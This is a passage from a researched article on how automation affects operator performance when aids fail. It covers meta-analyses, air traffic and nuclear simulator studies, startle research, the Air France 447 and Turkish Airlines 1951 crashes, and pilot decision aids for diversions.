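| Performance on a second task while the aid worked | 8 | 0.291 | 0.042 |
| Main task after a return to manual | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
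| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

The p value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

The benefit of a working aid is well supported. Performance on the main task rose with the degree of automation in 12 of the 16 experiments, did not change in three and fell in one. It is less certain that more automation makes failures harder to handle. When the aid stopped and people had to resume the task manually, performance was worse with more automation in five of nine experiments, practically unrelated to it in three and better in one.

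The tests were also more likely to support the trade-off because they were one-sided, counting only effects in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would have doubled the p values, and only the benefit to the main task would still have been significant. The p value reported for workload, 0.056, looks wrong, because the reported test statistic of −1.284 from 12 experiments corresponds to a p value of about 0.11. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments and rose in two, so it may well depend on what the aid requires its user to do.

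Ranking the results made it possible to combine very different experiments, but it discarded a lot of information. A half-second delay counts as much as a crash if both effects are statistically significant. A small experiment that misses a real effect counts as evidence of no effect. The situation awareness figure is also hard to interpret because it combines answers to questions about the situation with omission and commission errors. Those errors are failures of performance, so the figure is not clear evidence that poor awareness caused them.

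### The step from analysis to action

Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the step from analysing information to selecting an action mattered more than the others, so they looked separately at six experiments that compared aids on either side of it. In these, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual control. They concluded that operators should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual control is a serious concern.

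The reasoning is plausible, since people remember their own decisions better than someone else's. But the −0.90 figure is much less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual control, and both came from the same research group and used its life-support simulation.

One of the two studies tested 32 engineering students during the day and again between four and eight in the morning, when they had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and the other half had one that also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. Each session began and ended with a period without the aid.

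While the aids worked, the repairing aid protected students better against tiredness. Students who had it identified faults as quickly at night as by day, whereas those whose aid only diagnosed faults were slower at night at first. When the researchers took the aids away, the students who had used the repairing aid had much more trouble at night than by day, and the others did not. This is the pattern the trade-off predicts, although the statistical evidence for it was borderline.

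The researchers also had both aids give one wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day accepted it, but only one of the 16 who saw it at night did. The tired students had checked more of the necessary readings throughout, 97 per cent compared with 92 per cent, and had taken longer over each diagnosis. They seem to have known that they were tired and compensated for it, though they did somewhat worse on a second task. But they were staying up for one night of a paid experiment, and a controller on regular night shifts may not be able to keep up the same effort for months.

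Participants were not detectably more or less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis when the aid also made the repairs. So a higher degree of automation may make it harder to resume a task without making people any worse at spotting bad advice. Resuming a task and spotting bad advice both count as "performance after a failure", but an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

A robotic-arm experiment that Wickens describes better supports the proposed boundary. Participants at the University of Michigan moved a simulated arm, of the kind NASA uses in space, past obstacles to a target. They controlled it by hand alone, by hand with a line on the screen showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials with perfect guidance, the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot, which had given the best routine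 performance, now gave the worst results. The line alone had improved routine performance and did very little harm when it was wrong.

### Evidence from simulated air traffic control

In Arathi Sethumadhavan's *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, each of 72 participants controlled simulated aircraft with a collision detection system that worked at one of the four stages. When the system became unreliable, participants who had used more automated versions took significantly longer to detect a coming collision than those whose system only acquired information.

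Sethumadhavan also checked how closely people had monitored each aircraft's details. Lower awareness of altitudes and destinations statistically accounted for the slower detection.

The experiment suggests that more automation makes failures harder to handle, in a task much closer to a controller's than running a life-support system. It does not show that moving from automating analysis to automating action matters especially, because it compared higher automation with automation of the very first stage. It also isn't new evidence for the trade-off, because the 18 experiments already include a 2009 paper by Sethumadhavan that seems to report the same study. The sleep-loss experiment is also among the 18.

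The 2025 experiment by Bowden and colleagues does not fit well with the rule that more automation makes failures harder to handle. Highlighting has a lower degree of automation than automatic resolution, yet participants whose highlighting failed missed the conflict far more often than those whose automatic resolution failed. A designer who simply preferred early-stage aids would have made the worse choice. Highlighting leaves the decision to the controller, but it can take away the search that comes before any decision, and a controller who never looks at the two aircraft cannot use the skill the aid was supposed to preserve.

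It may therefore be more useful to ask which job the operator stops doing, and whether anything else would reveal the problem if the aid did that job badly. In the robotic-arm experiment, participants who followed the line by hand were still watching the arm and could see it approaching the table. When an aid fails to highlight something, the operator has no such visible sign of the failure.

### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

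Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four used anyone else, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance rose in one of the four, fell in another and did not change significantly in the other two. Only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with controllers contributed a result on return to manual, and that result was zero.

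This is a good reason to doubt that the averages apply to professionals, but it hardly shows that professionals are unaffected. In the icing experiment, one of the four, wrong information hurt airline pilots' performance more when the aid also recommended an action. The researchers' comparison omits this result because the pilots were following bad advice rather than resuming a task that an aid had dropped.

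In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear operating crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale plant simulator. Automation ranged from none to a computer system that carried out much of the procedure itself, and during the work a valve failed to close. Measured awareness of the plant rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault. The trade-off predicts instead that crews with more automation would be less aware of the plant and slower to deal with the valve.

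Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who came up with the lumberjack comparison, were not persuaded. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they object first that the failure was in the plant, not the automation. A valve broke while the procedure system kept working, and a better aid that still works could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve. The objection is fair if the system gave the crew useful help with the fault, but weaker if it carried on without reporting the valve, because missing a problem is one way an aid can fail.

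Their objection to the awareness measure seems stronger. Operators reported how important various plant readings were. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and only knowing whether it is open would help at that moment. The crews also answered after each scenario, when they had had time to work out what was going on.

The study also had only eight crews, so it could have missed a real difference in how they handled the fault. Every scenario included a stuck valve, which probably didn't surprise crews much after the first one. The researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not check whether crews traded better routine performance for worse handling of failures.

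The last objection, from Wickens and colleagues, is that the operators' own ratings deserved more weight. With more automation, operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the system, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves list both results as support for the trade-off. Experienced operators may sense that they would struggle in a worse emergency than the one in the simulator. They may also just dislike a system that takes over their work, and ratings cannot separate the two explanations.

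An earlier simulator experiment, also in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation, did measure routine work. Automated procedures made it more efficient and again had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion and continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence from complex workplaces. That warning is justified, but eight crews and one type of fault are too little evidence for their earlier claim that the model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the matter, in which many professional crews use aids with different degrees of automation for a long time and each aid then fails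 once.

### When an aid that weakens people still pays

Even if an aid makes people much worse at handling its failures, it can still prevent accidents. Suppose that controllers miss 5 per cent of conflicts without an aid. With one, they miss none while it works, but it fails on 1 per cent of conflicts and they miss half of those. They would then miss 0.5 per cent of conflicts overall.

Out of 10,000 conflicts, controllers without the aid miss 500. With it, they miss 50, or 0.5 per cent, all among the 100 conflicts where the aid fails. That is ten times the five they would have missed in those 100 without the aid, but the aid also prevents 495 misses among the other 9,900.

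The aid stops paying when its failure rate, multiplied by the share of failures that controllers miss, equals the unaided miss rate:

f × 0.5 = 0.05, so f = 0.10

An aid that fails on 10 per cent of conflicts therefore gives no benefit, and one that fails more often does harm. Even if controllers missed every failure, the aid would still help as long as it failed on fewer than 5 per cent of conflicts.

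With a simpler aid, controllers might miss 1 per cent of conflicts while it works and 20 per cent when it fails. If it also fails on 1 per cent of conflicts, they miss 0.99 × 1 per cent plus 0.01 × 20 per cent, or about 1.2 per cent overall. The more automated aid is better, at 0.5 per cent, even though controllers miss more conflicts when it fails. Its advantage shrinks if both aids fail more often, and the simpler aid is safer above a failure rate of about 3.2 per cent. A buyer who does not know whether the failure rate is 1 per cent or 5 per cent therefore cannot tell which aid is safer.

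In practice, the break-even point also depends on how often the aid fails. Wickens estimates that automation helps when it is more than about 75 per cent reliable, so people can benefit from an aid that is wrong far more than 10 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that frequent failures keep them checking. If controllers missed only 20 per cent of an aid's failures instead of half, the break-even failure rate in the example would be 25 per cent. A very reliable aid lowers the break-even rate, because people who have never seen it fail may miss nearly every failure.

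The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- It treats all missed conflicts as equally dangerous. An aid might fail mostly on unusual conflicts that leave little time to respond, and controllers might have missed many of those without it too.
- It spreads failures evenly. A power cut or a software fault can take the aid away from every aircraft in the sector at once, when a controller has no time to handle them all by hand.
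- It counts only misses. False alarms take up time, and an aid that carries out actions can create a conflict where there was none.
- It assumes that the traffic and the controllers' skills stay the same. If managers use the aid to put more aircraft in each sector, or if controllers get out of practice, the unaided miss rate will no longer be 5 per cent on the day the aid stops.

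## What happens in the seconds after an aid fails

After an aid fails, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what has failed, rebuild an understanding of the situation, choose a response and carry it out. These steps overlap, and operators can sometimes skip one. For example, a controller can separate two aircraft without knowing why the software did not. But a controller who cannot tell whether the software is still handling the other aircraft may have to check them all.

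### The time budget in a head-on conflict

Suppose that two airliners at the same altitude are flying straight towards each other, each at 480 knots. They are 40 miles apart, and the software that should have separated them has failed. Together they cover 16 nautical miles a minute, so the time until they break the five-mile minimum is

t = (D − 5) / 16

Here D is the distance between the aircraft in miles and t is in minutes. When D is 40, t is 2.19 minutes, or about 131 seconds. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people without highlighting took roughly 24 seconds longer to find a neglected conflict. In 24 seconds, D shrinks by 6.4 miles.

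The controller cannot use all 131 seconds, because the aircraft need room to get out of each other's way. If one turns through an angle θ and the other flies straight on, the closest they come is

m = D × sin(θ/2)

where D is now the distance between them when the turn takes effect. A 30-degree turn keeps them five miles apart only if D is at least 19.3 miles, and they reach that distance after 78 seconds. The table shows how a controller might spend the time, using invented figures for each step.

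| Step | Time taken | Time elapsed | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 5 s | 5 s | 38.7 miles |
| Working out what has failed | 10 s | 15 s | 36.0 miles |
| Rebuilding the picture | 15 s | 30 s | 32.0 miles |
| Choosing a response | 10 s | 40 s | 29.3 miles |
| Acting (radio call, reply and turn) | 20 s | 60 s | 24.0 miles |

With these times, a 30-degree turn lets the aircraft pass 6.2 miles apart. If the controller takes 24 seconds longer to notice the problem, the aircraft are only 17.6 miles apart when the turn takes effect, and with the same turn they pass 4.6 miles apart. A 35-degree turn would still be enough, but the controller has to realise that 30 degrees no longer works.

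### Aids that stop and aids that carry on

When an autopilot disconnects, it normally sets off an alarm and a warning light. The pilot should then notice within a second or two, unless they are too busy to hear the alarm. But they have to take over all the flying immediately, often while the problem that caused the disconnection continues.

When an aid keeps giving wrong output, the operator loses time before knowing there is a problem. The false information also makes the later steps harder, because it stays on the display among the readings the operator needs. *Startle Reflex*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes a crew whose main flight display began to give false readings. A second main display and the standby horizon agreed with each other, so comparing the three would have revealed the faulty one. The crew never treated the problem as a fault in a single system,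 and the aircraft hit the ground 80 seconds after the first false reading.

### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different reactions, though pilots and investigators often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they find. A pilot flying near a thunderstorm may half expect a lightning strike and still be startled by it. An unexplained change in the autopilot's mode can surprise pilots without startling them. Rivera, Talone and colleagues (2014), in *Startle And Surprise On The Flight Deck*, found surprise more often than startle in voluntary incident reports.

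Startle begins almost at once. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people's eyes closed as little as 53 milliseconds after the stimulus. People were worse at tracking a target for the first two seconds and took up to ten to return to normal. Performance on a visual matching task suffered for up to 31 seconds. In the head-on example, the aircraft get 2.7 miles closer in ten seconds and 8.3 miles closer in 31. Startled people attend to the apparent threat and have less attention for everything else. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warns that these reactions can narrow attention and lead to premature or incorrect actions.

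Surprise also draws attention to the unexpected event, but this interruption can be short. In one experiment that Sharma and colleagues cite, it lasted almost a second for 78 per cent of participants. Finding a new explanation for what is happening can take much longer. Psychologists call a person's current explanation a "frame", and it affects which facts seem relevant and which procedures come to mind. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is flying too fast will not readily remember how to recover from a stall.

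### Pilots who did not expect a stall

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice in a motion simulator, just after the pilots had practised stall recoveries. In both flights, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up. In one flight, the pilots knew a stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the other, the researchers had told them that this part of the experiment was about spatial illusions, and asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began.

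The deception worked, with pilots rating their surprise at 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.4 when they expected the stall. Startle ratings rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3. The researchers checked four parts of the recovery procedure.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
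| Pushed the nose down before anything else | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded promptly to the stall warning and avoided setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When the stall surprised them, pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, and lost an average of 1,693 feet instead of 1,508. No pilot did better when surprised. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra two seconds was the time it took to look up, because the surprised pilots were looking at the sickness scale, down beside the throttles, when the stall began.

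The distraction may also have affected how pilots carried out the procedure. A pilot who starts late faces a deeper stall and perhaps a dropping wing, and is more tempted to level the wings before lowering the nose. Surprise probably still caused much of the difference, since several pilots said they felt unprepared or had to change their idea of what was happening. All the pilots recovered safely. Their scores were modest even when they knew what was coming, so better-trained pilots might have coped better with the surprise.

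*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate startle from surprise. In it, 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, shifting cargo and two normal flights. During each event, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower clicks suggested that they had less attention to spare.

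Clicks were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Ratings of surprise had no separate effect. The full range of the startle scale would add only about a fifth of a second, and having to control the aircraft mattered more. Compared with a test on the runway, clicks were 0.46 seconds slower after the engine failure and accuracy was 30 percentage points lower. On a normal take-off, clicks were 0.13 seconds slower and accuracy was two points lower.

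Surprise may still be harmful. The main analysis compared pilots' ratings of the same event, so it could not detect an effect that was equal for everyone. The more surprising of the eight scenarios slowed pilots more, though they also tended to be more startling. The number-clicking task also measured only spare attention, not whether pilots understood what went wrong.

### Air France 447, where the automation disconnected

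The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows that noticing a failure immediately can do little to help. The systems on this aircraft and on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, described below, were rule-based and did not involve machine learning.

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust did too, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

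One co-pilot took control at once. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other said that they had lost the speeds, so the crew had noticed the failure and identified an important part of it. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. Keeping the nose and the engine power roughly where they had been would have given the crew time.

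The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, starting 46 seconds after the disconnection, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The pilot at the controls kept pulling back, which held the aircraft in the stall.

The stall warning then became misleading. The measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning needed, and it stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Raising the nose could silence it. The captain had returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

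The BEA thought that startle played a major role. Startle may well explain the first abrupt movements of the controls. It explains the following minutes less well, because its effects in laboratory experiments wear off within about half a minute, although real fear could last longer. A mistaken understanding of the situation fits the later part better. The pilots knew that some of their instruments had failed, which gave them a reason to doubt the others, including those showing a stall.

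### The HAIKU project's assistant for startled pilots

HAIKU, a European Union research project on AI assistants for aviation, set out to help pilots during startling events with a cockpit assistant. This was the first of six uses for AI listed in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The project ran from September 2022 to August 2025, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, a page in the European Commission's transport research database.

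A prototype from Toulouse fits that description. Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, in *FOCUS*, designed it for a pilot flying alone, who has no colleague to help. They cite the BEA's finding that training did not "promote and test the capacity to react to the unexpected". (Varied and unpredictable scenarios seem to make such training more effective, as Montague reports of Landman's research.)

FOCUS is designed to calm the pilot and restore situation awareness at the same time. Green light in the cockpit brightens and dims over ten seconds to guide the pilot's breathing, and a wristband vibrates like a heartbeat at 60 beats a minute. An eye tracker records which readings the pilot has looked at. If the pilot neglects the airspeed, for example, a coloured box appears around it and stays until the tracker registers a glance.

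Five pilots tried FOCUS in an Airbus A320 simulator. All five flew an approach in which lightning struck the aircraft and disconnected the automation, and three also flew a take-off in which the cargo shifted. They liked the boxes, and one said the assistant had pointed out a speed change they had missed. They were less convinced by the calming functions. They found it hard to follow the breathing light while dealing with the failures, and nobody noticed the wristband during the exercises. The pilots were unsure whether FOCUS would reduce the harmful effects of startle.

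The eye tracker also missed some glances, so red boxes stayed around readings that pilots were already looking at. When several boxes appeared at once, pilots found it harder to decide where to look first. An assistant meant to help pilots after an aid fails can therefore create another problem while they are dealing with the failure.

Nobody flew the same events without FOCUS for comparison, so the trial cannot show whether it helps pilots recover. The experimenters also decided when a pilot was startled, because the prototype could not detect it. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists reports on two rounds of validation among HAIKU's results. But *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of cockpit assistants by some of the designers, cites only the five-pilot trial of FOCUS and still describes automatic detection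 as a future step.

Software may be able to detect when a pilot is startled. Sharma and colleagues trained models on recordings of heartbeat, skin conductance, blood flow and breathing from 34 people with no flying experience. Half heard a 100-decibel noise, and the other half saw their display suddenly switch to reverse video. The best models distinguished the two groups with 85.7 per cent accuracy, using ten seconds of recording. Each test used a fifth of the data, which covered only about seven people. The models may also have learned to recognise the body's response to a loud noise, which would not help much with a pilot startled by something quiet.

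### Faults that an autopilot hides

An autopilot can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. If the right engine loses power, the aircraft tends to roll and turn to the right. A pilot flying by hand feels the need for more and more correction, but an autopilot makes the correction itself and keeps the wings level. The first obvious sign may come when the autopilot can correct no further or the pilot disconnects it.

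*Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet in February 1985. The crew knew about the engine, but the autopilot was countering the aircraft's roll as it slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the 747 rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

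In January 2021, the automation on a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 was flying a right turn when the left engine's thrust lever moved back. The aircraft began to roll slowly to the left, and the crew did not notice until an alert sounded. The autopilot had turned the control wheel fully to the right to counter the roll. According to van den Eijkel, the wheel's position helped convince the crew that they were banking too far right. The pilot steered left, and the aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing everyone on board.

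Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested whether pilots notice gradual faults sooner when flying by hand. At Delft University of Technology, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft with two such faults. In one, the left engine lost all power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice made the elevator less effective, so the nose tended to rise. Each pilot met both faults twice, once with the autopilot and once without, with other flights mixed in as distractions. No warning sounded in either case.

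| Problem | Average detection time with autopilot | Average detection time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.4 s | 20.8 s |
| Ice | 77.7 s | 69.8 s |

Pilots noticed the engine failure equally fast with the autopilot on and when flying by hand, but from different signs. With the autopilot on, 13 noticed a drop in manifold pressure, a measure of engine power. When flying by hand, 13 noticed the aircraft's motion and the need to correct it, and only seven noticed the gauge first. The autopilot hid some of the motion but seems to have left pilots more time to look at the engine readings.

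No gauge showed the ice. Pilots flying by hand noticed the problem eight seconds sooner than those using the autopilot, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). Eight pilots using the autopilot noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting the nose without realising it, so a pilot's own habits can hide a fault much as an autopilot can.

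The simulator's control column moved whenever the autopilot steered, and this was how the other 12 pilots using the autopilot found the ice problem. Only two of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column didn't notice the problem until the stall, compared with six of the seven who didn't keep their hands there. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been more careful and noticed sooner anyway, but feeling it move probably helped. On some newer aircraft, the controls don't move with the autopilot, so pilots wouldn't get this sign.

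Some pilots noticed the problem but misidentified its cause. Only six suggested ice, while others suspected a jammed elevator, a trim fault or shifting cargo. Nearly all the pilots were unfamiliar with the aircraft, and they had been told to call out anything unusual. On an ordinary flight they would know the aircraft better but expect fewer faults.

### Turkish Airlines 1951, where the automation acted on a false reading

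On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. At almost 2,000 feet, its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read minus eight feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the automatic throttle used that altimeter, so it reduced the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown.

The idle engines looked normal at first because the aircraft had joined the descent path from above and needed to lose height and speed. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked correctly. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the path, so the descent still looked normal while the speed fell.

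At about 750 feet, the speed dropped below the crew's target of 144 knots. The cockpit displays showed the falling speed, the rising nose and the throttle's mode, but the crew were still completing their landing checks and did not react. They had seen signs that the altimeter was faulty, but their manuals did not explain that the throttle depended on it.

At 460 feet the control column shook to warn of a stall. The first officer immediately pushed the column and the throttle levers forward. The captain then took over, which seems to have interrupted the first officer. The automatic throttle was still engaged and pulled the levers back to idle. The crew applied full power nine seconds after the warning began, but the aircraft had already stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover. The crash killed nine of the 135 people on board.

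The Air France crew had more than four minutes and never worked out what was happening. The first officer of the Turkish aircraft reacted correctly within moments, but the crew did not notice the failure until almost no time was left. The automatic throttle was also still on and counteracted the first officer's response. An operator who takes over from a faulty aid may have to switch it off first.

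### Controllers whose tools disappeared and then malfunctioned

Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, included both kinds of failure in one simulation. Twenty professional controllers in Toulouse handled dense traffic, averaging more than 15 aircraft, with up to three conflicts at once. For the first eight minutes they had tools that adjusted aircraft speeds to resolve conflicts, listed coming conflicts and highlighted important information. The tools then disappeared for eight minutes and came back with faults for the last eight. The conflict solver marked aircraft as taken care of without resolving the conflict, and another tool predicted conflicts that made no sense.

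The researchers recorded brain activity through 16 electrodes and lost three controllers' data to technical problems. They used the recordings from the other 17 to estimate workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort every second. They also calculated how well changes in each measure predicted later changes in the others, and combined the results into a single score, the "human performance envelope". A higher score means the five measures were more closely connected.

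Neither this score nor the controllers' performance differed significantly between the three phases. Borghini and colleagues suggest that controllers always try to do their best. That is possible, but the design could easily have missed a short disruption. If a controller struggled for 30 seconds after the tools disappeared, those seconds would make up only 6 per cent of the phase.

All the controllers also went through the phases in the same order. They had had 16 minutes to get used to the traffic by the time the tools malfunctioned, which could have offset any harm. The published results do not include when each controller noticed the faults, so they cannot show how long a malfunctioning aid went unchallenged.

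The brain score did rise and fall with performance (a correlation of 0.5 within individual controllers), but the measure of performance was unusual. Each minute, controllers rated how satisfied they were with their handling of the traffic in an on-screen window. The researchers divided an expert's rating of the controller by this self-rating, and then by the time taken to answer. If two controllers answer equally fast and the expert gives both a 4, the one who chose a self-rating of 2 gets twice the score of the one who chose 4. The measure therefore rises with modesty as well as skill, and it does not include the distance between aircraft.

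The recordings may still be useful for studying how controllers' mental states change during a shift. To learn what happens after a failure, researchers would need to record, in the same simulation, when the controller first looks at the neglected aircraft, questions the tool and gives an instruction to separate the aircraft.

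## Displays and explanations that let operators check advice

Suppose an aid recommends a climb to 37,000 feet while another aircraft is about to descend through that level. A controller can catch the mistake by comparing the two flight paths, but only if the screen shows both, the comparison is quick, and the controller has some reason to doubt the advice. Designers try to meet these needs through transparency, the degree to which an aid shows what it is doing, why, and how certain its advice is.

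A clear display makes advice easier to check, which lowers c in the earlier rule for when to check, and makes a check more likely to reveal an error, which raises q. If the aid also shows its confidence level, the operator can estimate p, the probability that the advice is wrong, separately for each recommendation.

### Quick checks and stated confidence

On many radar screens, a controller can draw a line between two aircraft and read the distance and compass bearing from one to the other. The controller can use this range-and-bearing tool to check a conflict aid without relying on the aid's predictions. If the bearing hardly changes while the distance shrinks, the aircraft will pass close to each other.

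The two crossing airliners described at the start are 59.5 miles apart, with the northbound one on a bearing of 137.7 degrees from the eastbound one. Two minutes later they are 36.9 miles apart, and the bearing has changed by only 1.7 degrees, to 139.4. If neither turns, they will pass 2.8 miles apart. If the northbound aircraft had started 60 miles from the crossing point instead of 44, the bearing would have changed by 5.1 degrees in the same two minutes, and they would pass 14 miles apart.

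This check takes two readings and a wait between them. It also uses radar positions, so it cannot reveal an error in those positions. More generally, an optional tool helps only if the controller decides to use it, and the controllers most likely to accept wrong advice are probably the ones who see no reason to check it.

A confidence figure beside the advice could give operators a reason to check it. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they could see its confidence. But the figure has to be calibrated, meaning that advice labelled 95 per cent certain is right 95 per cent of the time, and models can give high confidence to wrong advice.

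Even a calibrated confidence figure can mislead. Suppose an aid labels each of 1,020 recommendations 95 per cent certain. It is right about 960 of 1,000 ordinary conflicts and nine of 20 unusual ones. In total, 969 recommendations are correct, which is exactly 95 per cent, so the label is accurate on average. But the advice on unusual conflicts is wrong more often than right. An aid built with machine learning could easily have this problem.

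### Recommending an airport or showing the options

Zhang and colleagues studied diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the pilots have to choose another airport. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone, with the aid on a tablet. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

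- **Recommendations:** Once an emergency began, the aid ranked the nearby airports and marked up to three as recommended.
- **Continuous support:** Throughout the flight, yellow and red highlights marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. In an emergency the highlights changed to suit the problem, but the aid never recommended an airport.
- **Both:** Pilots had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
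- **Plain table:** Pilots saw the same information about each airport without highlights or recommendations, and only once an emergency began.

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, without machine learning. It combined many criteria, such as the fuel left on arrival, so pilots would still have found it hard to work out why one airport scored higher than another.

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies. An engine failed on the way from Geneva to London, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea after leaving Tenerife, and a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land there.

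Pilots did not decide faster with recommendations than with continuous support, although the researchers had expected them to. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table, compared with 99 seconds sooner for continuous support and 119 for both. In the medical emergency, recommendations alone gave no clear advantage over the plain table, but pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone. After the Hamburg closure, when there was no time pressure, decision times did not differ significantly.

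Pilots seem to have spent the time the recommendations saved on checking them. Those who had only recommendations first saw the tool after the emergency began, so they had to find out whether the suggested airport was suitable. Pilots with continuous support had already looked over the airports, and many had one in mind. If a recommendation matched their plan, they could accept it quickly. One pilot who had used the plain table predicted that people would want to question the computer and also decide for themselves, and said "you'll probably need ages to figure it all out".

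The 82-second difference did not reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.073), though the researchers counted it as significant under a looser one. They also started timing when the pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so the times excluded earlier preparation. Being able to do that work during a quiet part of the flight is an advantage. However, pilots with the plain table or recommendations alone could not use the tool before the emergency, so early access to the information may have helped as much as the highlights did. Adding a fifth group that had the plain table throughout the flight could have separated the two effects.

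Preparation helped less when the situation changed. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft had moved by the time they finished. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that would require a quick landing, so their plans did not suit the closure.

The Hamburg closure also tested whether pilots would notice that the aid did not consider traffic. The aid recommended Hanover, which has good ground connections to Hamburg and was one of the airline's preferred choices. But many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and any pilot who asked about this learned that Hanover was running out of room.

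| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover | Pilots who rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover significantly more often than those with the plain table. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, which may be right, but the numbers are too small to show it. The difference between six out of eight pilots and three out of eight has a two-sided p value of about 0.31. In addition, two of the pilots with the plain table avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, without considering the traffic.

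The highlights also misled some pilots, even though the aid made no recommendation. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the aid marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many of those with highlights found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe.

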